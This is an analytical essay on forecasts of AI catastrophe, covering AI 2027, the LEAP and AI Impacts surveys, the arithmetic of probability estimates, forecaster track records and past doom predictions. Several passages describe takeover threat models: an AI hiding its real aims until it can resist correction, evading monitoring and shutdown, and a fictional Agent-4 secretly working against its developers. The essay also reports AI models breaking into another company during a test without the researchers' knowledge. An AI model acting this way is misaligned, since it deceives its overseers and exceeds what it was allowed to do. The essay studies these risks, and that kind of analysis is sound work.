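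*AI 2027* tells the story in more detail. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. In early 2027 OpenBrain has AI that writes software better than its best engineers, and by the autumn it has a system called Agent-4 that outperforms any human AI researcher. Then OpenBrain's staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. A Chinese rival is only months behind, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

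In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. People hand over more and more of the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside experts, who build safer systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small group ends up with enormous power. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* summarizes the worldview behind the story as the belief that automating AI research will cause a surge in capabilities and that the greatest danger is handing power to AI systems.

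Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of this picture. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because companies, laws and habits took time to adapt. They think AI can do serious harm, but they expect people to remain in control and have time to respond. They give no P(doom) because they think nobody has a sound way to estimate one.

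### The case for catastrophe, step by step

Most high estimates depend on four linked claims: very capable AI systems will be developed, their aims will go wrong, attempts to correct them will fail, and the damage will be catastrophic.

The median LEAP expert gave an 80 percent chance that before 2100 most of the panel will agree AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all desk work at a reasonable cost. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Pessimists expect it much sooner, because AI that can do AI research could help build its successor. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system's abilities in a laboratory are a poor guide to how much power it will have in the world, since hospitals, banks and armies adopt new tools slowly. They also doubt that AI can greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as predicting political events, where chance limits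 how well anyone can do. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, which is some evidence against this but doesn't show that AI can get much further ahead.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could end up with the wrong aims because developers don't write its aims as they would write ordinary software. They train it until it behaves well, and many different aims could produce the same good behavior during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favored humans who had many children but produced people who use contraception. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI prone to misreading its instructions badly would fail at small tasks, so companies would not trust it with large ones. Pessimists can point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test,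 without the knowledge of the researchers running it. The incident weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's answer because it shows that AI agents can do serious things nobody authorized, but it does not show that the models were seeking power for its own sake.

An AI system with the wrong aims is a disaster only if people can't correct it. Pessimists argue that almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and nobody changes it, so a capable system would have reason to hide its real aims until it could resist correction. Developers who discovered the problem only then might not get another chance to correct it. Optimists think people will have several chances, because companies can limit a system's access, monitor it, use other AI systems to check its work and shut it down. They argue that the system would have to defeat all these defenses at once.

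Finally, killing a tenth of humanity would mean more deaths than any war or pandemic has caused. In the pessimists' scenarios, an AI that is better than people at science and strategy designs a pathogen or gains control of weapons and factories. Skeptics reply that people live almost everywhere, that an AI would depend on power stations and factories that people run, and that a system could do terrible damage without killing nearly that many people. LEAP's forecasters disagreed about this last step in particular. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one that large could happen.

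### How the steps multiply

Modest disagreements about each step can produce much larger disagreements about the total. If a forecaster gives each of the four steps a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6 percent. If each step gets 80 percent, the total is 41 percent, and if each gets 20 percent, it is 0.16 percent. A fourfold difference on each step therefore becomes a 256-fold difference in the total.

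The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, to estimate the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided the argument into six steps, gave each a probability between 40 and 95 percent, and arrived at a total of about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of multiplication often makes things look too unlikely, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50 percent chance at each stage and concluded that his overall chance was about 2 percent. But a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance of surviving the sixth should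 be well above 50 percent.

The steps toward an AI catastrophe are probably correlated in the same way. Suppose very capable AI has arrived, and a forecaster thinks it equally likely that such systems are easy or hard to control:

| Step | If AI is easy to control | If AI is hard to control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims go wrong | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Correction fails | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Damage is catastrophic | 30% | 70% | 50% |
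| All three happen | 0.6% | 39.2% | 19.9% |

The true chance is about 20 percent, while multiplying the three averages (50, 40 and 50 percent) gives only 10 percent. Multiplying gives too low a figure because wrong aims are evidence that AI is hard to control. Once the aims have gone wrong, the chance that correction also fails rises from 40 to 58 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But it is hard to imagine a world where they have, and few people do it well. Even then, this forecaster's 20 percent is an average of two very different probabilities, 0.6 percent and 39 percent. Finding out how hard AI is to control would change that average far more than refining the estimate of any one step.

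Pessimists can also multiply the chances of things going right. If humanity has to deploy ten dangerous systems and each has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all ten safely is only about 60 percent. The estimate therefore depends partly on whether the forecaster lists the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen or the things that must go right to avoid one. The ten risks may also be correlated, since one good method of control could make all ten systems safe, and the chance of getting through would then be higher than 60 percent.

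### Base rates or the details of the technology

Good forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust it for the details of the case. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Technology has never wiped out humanity or killed a tenth of it within five years, so a forecaster who starts from past technologies will begin with a very low probability and need strong evidence to raise it much.

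Estimates based on past events depend on which events count as similar. A pessimist might look at what happened to other human species and many large animals after modern humans arrived, and start with a high probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all the comparisons people have tried, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. They argue that none of these gives any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

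Pessimists therefore reason mainly from the technology, for example from how training works and how quickly AI systems have improved. In most fields this method does worse than adjusting a base rate, because a detailed story can sound convincing even when it is false. AI may be an exception, because both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, according to Astral Codex Ten. Some experts the author consulted were unconvinced because AI capabilities tend to improve together, which means that what looks like many failed forecasts may be a single large mistake.

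Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters and experts both raised their expectations of how much AI will change society by 2040, but the superforecasters raised theirs by almost twice as much. In 2025, the largest group of superforecasters thought AI would probably rank as a technology of the decade, like credit cards, while in 2026 the largest group expected it to be a technology of the century, like electricity.

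But underestimating AI progress doesn't prove that someone has underestimated the danger. Faster progress makes very capable systems more likely to arrive and leaves less time to prepare for them, but pessimists still have to show that the systems' aims will go wrong and that nobody will be able to correct them. In the LEAP figures, the median expert's estimate for 2100 is 10 percent even assuming rapid progress, far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AGI or something similar arrived by 2070, but four times 0.38 percent is only about 1.5 percent. A large part of the disagreement must therefore be about what very capable AI would do rather than when it will arrive.

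### How the question changes the answer

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked different groups of researchers different versions of the question. One group estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and its median answer was 5 percent. Another group estimated the chance that this will happen because people are unable to control AI, and its median answer was 10 percent. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Mentioning loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

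Wording also affects answers to questions about dates. In that survey, the median researcher thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and an even chance that they could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The two milestones aren't identical, but a 69-year gap is hard to explain without the difference in wording.

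In its first LEAP survey, the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute at first described as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The blogger titotal pointed out the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected both its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*. A commenter also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who doubts that such robots will exist by 2030 expects less progress than the slow scenario describes.

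Definitions of catastrophe matter even more. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought that 18 of them each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. The study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad as a catastrophe. That definition is closer to LEAP's question about smaller disasters than to the one for which LEAP's experts gave 0.3 percent by 2030. They gave a smaller disaster a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying those numbers gives roughly 16 percent by 2031, so the two groups may not disagree much.

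Other definitions leave out outcomes that pessimists fear. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* explains that the 2022 tournament asked about extinction and mass death. Neither category would include an AI that took permanent control of the world without killing many people, but many pessimists would include it in their P(doom). Comparing their numbers with the tournament's therefore makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

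### Who answers

People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, attend conferences on them and fill in long surveys about them. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 percent to extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Epoch AI found that entrants in a popular contest to forecast AI progress in 2025 tended to be junior, expect powerful AI fairly soon and think a catastrophe likely. About 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 completed its survey, and we don't know how worried the others were. In the tournament, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may be an unusual group.

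Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggests they are not. This doesn't have to conflict with AI Impacts' 5 percent, since a researcher may write down 5 percent when a form asks for a number and still rarely think about extinction. But headlines based on the two surveys would give opposite impressions of AI researchers.

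Skilled forecasters also disagree. The forum comment *This 25% forecast is an order of magnitude different* notes that Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, once estimated the risk from AI at 25 percent when the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2 to 2.5 percent. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an even wider gap between a worried group, which put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and a skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, which put it at 0.12 percent.

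### Do the forecasts allow for people's response?

LEAP's main question is whether a catastrophe will occur, so an answer should account for whatever people do to prevent one. The panelists who expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules did take this into account. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

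Experts in the MIT study made two sets of forecasts. One assumed "business as usual," which according to MIT FutureTech means that companies and governments carry on with their existing practices. The other assumed reasonable, affordable precautions, and the number of risks with a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. The experts therefore considered the danger serious but thought people could remove much of it.

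Personal P(doom) figures, including Hubinger's, rarely come with such explanations. Even the LEAP panelists who wrote about society's response seem to have been thinking of rules that follow accidents, which are not an effect of anyone's forecast. None of these surveys measures how much forecasters think their own warnings will change the outcome.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They argue that forecasters have no comparable past cases and no reliable theory to calculate from, as there is for asteroid impacts, so they must rely on personal judgment. Expressing that judgment as a percentage, they say, makes it look more rigorous than it is. They believe a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the release of open AI models, owes those people a justification, and that a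 forecaster's estimate doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

A good record on other questions is limited evidence that a forecaster is right about AI catastrophe, because the usual scoring rules barely distinguish one small probability from another. Suppose the true chance of some event is 0.38 percent and a forecaster says 3 percent. The expected Brier penalty for that error is about 0.0007. The penalty for saying 60 percent when the true chance is 50 percent is 0.01, about 15 times as much. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of eight about rare disasters and still rank near the top of an ordinary tournament.

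The Oxford philosopher Véliz takes the wide spread of the predictions as a sign that we can learn little about the world from them. But in the same passage she writes that the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth than the high ones. If that is right, the predictions can't be meaningless, because some are more accurate than others.

Defenders of numerical forecasts can also answer that officials have to act with or without a percentage. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is treating the chance as very small, and it has no more evidence for that than the forecasters have for their estimates. A stated number at least lets other people ask how the forecaster reached it. Decisions also don't always require an exact figure. Most national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*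 (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

The differences between one person's forecasts may be more useful than the forecasts themselves. Nobody can check whether the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is really 5 percent, but an expert who gives 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid progress clearly implies which way policy should lean. Harford sees promise in forecasts of smaller disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because we can observe those and may learn something from them about larger ones. He is less sure about P(doom) itself, and wonders whether exchanging such numbers helps people start a serious conversation about AI or avoid it.

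## How accurate have AI forecasters been so far?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts rated the danger from AI several times higher than superforecasters did. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate on these questions as experts answering in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

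Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

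The four results aren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four scores. Counted as a single surprise, they are two to four times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. Treating them as independent would inflate that factor to about 65.

That result still favors the group that worries more about AI, but the climate questions are a reason not to make too much of it. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters there too, and they were further from the truth. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was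 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own technology, which would explain why they were more accurate than superforecasters about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon removal.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This was a weak test because only some of the questions were about AI, and many of the others were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. Individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Questions that people can answer well by predicting more of the same are a poor way to find out who understands a new technology, so the result leaves open whether better forecasters are more or less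 worried about AI. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes commissioned predictions for MATH and MMLU. Within a year, the actual scores were at the far upper end of what the forecasters had thought possible. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The jump was real but smaller than the percentages suggest. A reader replied that the hard section had only 15 problems at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five of them,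 and earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

### Worried forecasters and the results for 2025

A group made up largely of pessimists did better. Of the 421 people who entered the contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to outperform human workers at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

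| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
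| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters had an easier job than those in the tournament because they were looking one year ahead instead of three and had already seen AI beat expectations. They were close on two of the benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest errors were outside the benchmarks, where they expected about half the revenue the companies earned and more than three times as much public concern as there was.

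On one-year forecasts, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI timelines, came third. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Cotra's record also shows that a forecaster can do well over one year and badly over several. In 2020 she published an influential model of when transformative AI would arrive, based on how much computing power it might need. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed better algorithms would make AI about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the real figure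 was closer to 200 percent. That error and a few smaller ones in the same direction made the whole estimate inaccurate.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace for each of the scenario's numerical predictions. Overall, they found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its annualized revenue, at around $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

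Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, so they were grading their own predictions, and some of their choices affected the result. They averaged the predictions within each category first, which gave 58 to 66 percent depending on the method. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. They rejected equal weighting because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. They could also grade the length of coding task that AI can complete in two ways. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace shown in their original graph, which contained an error, and at 104 percent of the pace in a central projection from their model.

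*AI 2027* got its lowest grade for its prediction of how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, told a reader that it had made this prediction before METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI coding tools. Because of the trial, the group lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. One of the graders told Second Thoughts, a blog that reviewed the scenario, that the low score came mostly from this correction and not from slow progress afterward.

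An outside grader might have chosen differently on each of these points, but the forecasters deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to grade and then publishing an unflattering result. The grade also compares the pace of events with a single scenario, and doesn't measure how good the forecasters' probabilities were. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, and that adding detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely to come true.

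If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the story's leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A delay of about two years would do little to reassure anyone who fears the leap itself. Whether it will happen at all matters more, and the results for 2025 provide little evidence about that.

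Some bolder forecasts are nearly due. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6 percent. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series, predicted that AI would be doing the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) left this prediction open, because AI systems had become good at coding but nobody had shown one doing research unaided from start to finish.

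### Right about AI, wrong about the harm

Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like" is probably the best-known successful forecast of recent AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, says that he got almost all of it right and lists some exceptions. US restrictions on chip exports to China and AI victories over people at the board game Diplomacy both came sooner than he predicted. He was too pessimistic about how people would use AI, since he expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

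Someone who predicts every benchmark result correctly can still be wrong about harm, because harm depends on more than capability. For AI propaganda to do harm, someone has to want to use the tool, it has to work better than the methods they already have, and platforms and readers have to fail to resist it. For AI systems to cause a catastrophe, their aims have to go wrong or someone has to misuse them, and then people have to fail to stop the damage.

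Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, have identical and excellent records on AI progress. Both think there is an 80 percent chance that AI will outperform people at nearly everything by 2040. Ana thinks such systems would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, because she expects them to be very hard to control, while Ben puts it at 2 percent. Ana's P(doom) is therefore 40 percent and Ben's is 1.6 percent. If AI keeps improving as fast as they predicted and both raise their 80 percent to 95, Ana's P(doom) rises to 47.5 percent and Ben's to 1.9 percent, so hers is still 25 times his. Because they made the same predictions about speed, scoring those predictions can't show which of them is right about control.

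The speed of AI progress can matter more than it does in this example. The median LEAP expert's risk figures for 2100 were 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. Someone who accepted those figures and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk at 6 percent, then raise it to 10 percent on learning that progress will be rapid. So a forecaster who was right about speed deserves somewhat more attention on risk than one who was wrong.

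Forecasters have made a few scorable predictions that concern harm more directly. Entrants in the 2025 contest gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" that year, and it did. Epoch AI suggests that the entrants underestimated how much a language model could help people who aren't experts. But the rating describes what a model could help someone do, so it can go up without anyone building a weapon. Claims about whether a system has the right aims are even harder to score. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that benchmarks and revenue can be graded rigorously, but that nobody can grade a claim that a model is safe until something goes wrong.

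### Forecasts over decades

Most predictions of AI catastrophe cover decades, and researchers have scored very few forecasts of that length. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to judge, and that for others the necessary data are missing or unreliable.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence. It scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

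Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it better than generalists did. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that the specialists' advantage grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. Given one country that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and one that didn't, specialists would rate the first as the greater risk about 97 percent of the time, and generalists about 89 percent. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders.

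This shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it is far from showing that anyone can do so for AI. The samples were tiny, and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and for familiar reasons. According to the follow-up, most of the questions were probably easy. AI capabilities change quickly, and there are no past AI catastrophes for specialists to learn from.

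The closest parallel in the study is nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11 percent, and the others put it at 18 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But both groups had thought this outcome likely, at 89 and 82 percent, so it is little evidence that either group forecasts better. If someone had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the others would have scored better. Over 100 years the groups gave nearly the same estimates, 40 and 42 percent, so Tetlock and colleagues could not use the specialists' better record to narrow the uncertainty about the coming century.

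If one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade and another gives 0.3 percent, ten years without a catastrophe are only about 1.1 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. A safe decade would therefore be only slight evidence for the more optimistic forecast.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of cataclysms by the logarithm of the probability, because the Brier score is too lenient toward people who dismiss a disaster that then happens. Someone who had said 0.1 percent would get a Brier score of 0.998, not much worse than the 0.81 of someone who had said 10 percent. Under the logarithmic rule, their penalties would be 6.9 and 2.3. The logarithmic rule gives forecasters a stronger reason not to round small dangers down to zero, but it still doesn't help much in judging who was right while the disaster hasn't happened.

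The forecasters of 1988 and 1997 also overestimated, on average, how likely countries were to acquire nuclear weapons. Both scoring rules count that as an error, even if the danger was real and governments averted it.

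## Did earlier forecasts of catastrophe fail because they were wrong or because people acted?

For about a century, people have predicted that technology would soon destroy civilization, and it hasn't. Critics of AI pessimism argue that if earlier forecasters were wrong about famine, pollution and nuclear war, today's are probably wrong about AI.

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor finds no widespread fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War. Since then, people have feared bombing, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI. Each time, he says, intellectuals describe a disaster that is possible in principle, activists and journalists leap to the claim that it will arrive within a decade or two, and most people lose interest after 20 or 30 years. He doesn't think this pattern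 refutes any particular forecast, and he tells readers to judge each one on its technical merits.

Recht (2026) is harsher in *The Doom Franchise*, comparing AI pessimists to millenarian cults that have acquired computers. He says their charts and simulations give an illusion of objectivity, as he thinks those of the 1970s did. But he also calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what AI companies are already spending heavily to build. This is hard to square with the comparison to failed prophets, since nobody was spending money to bring about the famines predicted for the 1970s. If a scenario is a well-funded plan, its predictions about capabilities should come true more often than an ordinary prophecy. Recht adds that technologists want a machine god that will kill people or keep them as pets, but people can want to build superintelligence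 without wanting that outcome.

### Famine and the limits to growth

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*. Its prologue predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, 2026). The book sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

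The population grew as Ehrlich expected, but starvation on the scale he predicted never came. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn’t the First Earth Day’s Predictions Come True?* credits the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and modern farming methods. It began in Mexico in the 1940s and was accelerating when Ehrlich wrote. So people did prevent a great deal of hunger, but they had started more than 20 years before his warning.

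Ehrlich later conceded that he had overstated his case. According to a summary on the book-trading site PaperBackSwap, he also said that famine was less severe partly because birth rates fell, as his book had urged. Lower birth rates can explain only a little of his error, because babies who were never born in the 1970s would have eaten only a small part of that decade's food. He had also written that no program begun in 1968 could prevent the famines, so his forecast would have been wrong even if a program had prevented them. Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* blames his warning for a wave of repression around the world.

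*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to judge because the decline it predicted is only now due. Landau-Taylor nevertheless counts it among the failures, and Recht puts it in the same tradition as Ehrlich's book. It used a computer model called World3, which links population, industry, food, services, natural resources and pollution. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the book concluded that if people kept pursuing growth without regard for environmental costs, food supplies, living standards and eventually population would fall sharply during the 21st century. It presented several scenarios with different assumptions, and not all of them ended in collapse. In the "standard run", Resilience notes, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s.

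Researchers have compared the scenarios with data several times. Graham Turner found that the data most closely matched a scenario that ends in collapse. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a later version of the model and found that two other scenarios fitted best. Growth stops in both, but only one ends in collapse, which is caused by pollution. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's parameters to match the data better. Their version still predicts collapse in the coming decade, though most of its peaks are higher and a few years later than in the original.

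These matches are weaker evidence than they sound. In all the scenarios, population and output grow for decades before the paths separate, mostly after 2020, and many models of steady growth would fit those decades too. None of the comparisons could test the downturn, which is the model's distinctive prediction. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, add that some of the model's key quantities, including nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution, are hard to check against available data. However, Landau-Taylor points out that food, metals and fuels are far more abundant than when the book appeared. That counts against anyone who expected them to run out quickly, but it doesn't settle whether a decline will come later this century.

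### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs break down in the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17 percent a year.

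Governments and companies acted on the warning. The Carter administration ordered manufacturers to replace CFCs where easy substitutes existed and stepped up research into others, according to IFLScience's *Without acting on ozone depletion things would have been even worse*. When scientists observed the damage in the mid-1980s, replacements were available or nearly ready. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the treaty and its amendments ended most CFC production. By the 2000s, the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere was falling.

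*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world in which nobody gave the warning. Production of ozone-depleting chemicals grows by 3 percent a year from 1974, far more slowly than it had been growing. The simulated atmosphere loses 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. By 2060, sunburn-causing radiation more than doubles in northern mid-latitude summers. UCAR's *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits* describes another model, in which the Montreal Protocol prevents about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer in the United States.

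A simulation can't prove what would have happened, and Newman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict how much CFC production would have grown. But there is unusually good evidence that this danger was real. Scientists confirmed the chemistry in the laboratory and in the atmosphere, and the model reproduces past ozone levels well. Some of the damage also occurred, and a hole in the ozone layer still opens over Antarctica each year.

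The early forecasts were also conditional. One from 1979 predicted an ozone loss of 15 to 18 percent if CFCs added 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere. That condition was never met, since total chlorine was only about 3.6 parts per billion in 2006 and slowly declining. The absence of the predicted loss therefore doesn't show that the forecast was false, but scientists can still test the theory behind it against the smaller losses they observed.

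### The year-2000 problem

Programmers had often stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s many people expected widespread failures on January 1, 2000. Some expected society to break down, because they thought microchips in elevators, aircraft and factories would fail too. American businesses and government spent about $100 billion on preparations, and one journalist estimated the worldwide total at $500 billion.

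The Y2K bug did not cause a disaster. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem lists hundreds of reported faults, including delayed Medicare payments, double-billed credit cards and a degraded spy-satellite system, but says none caused serious disruption. The committee concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary.

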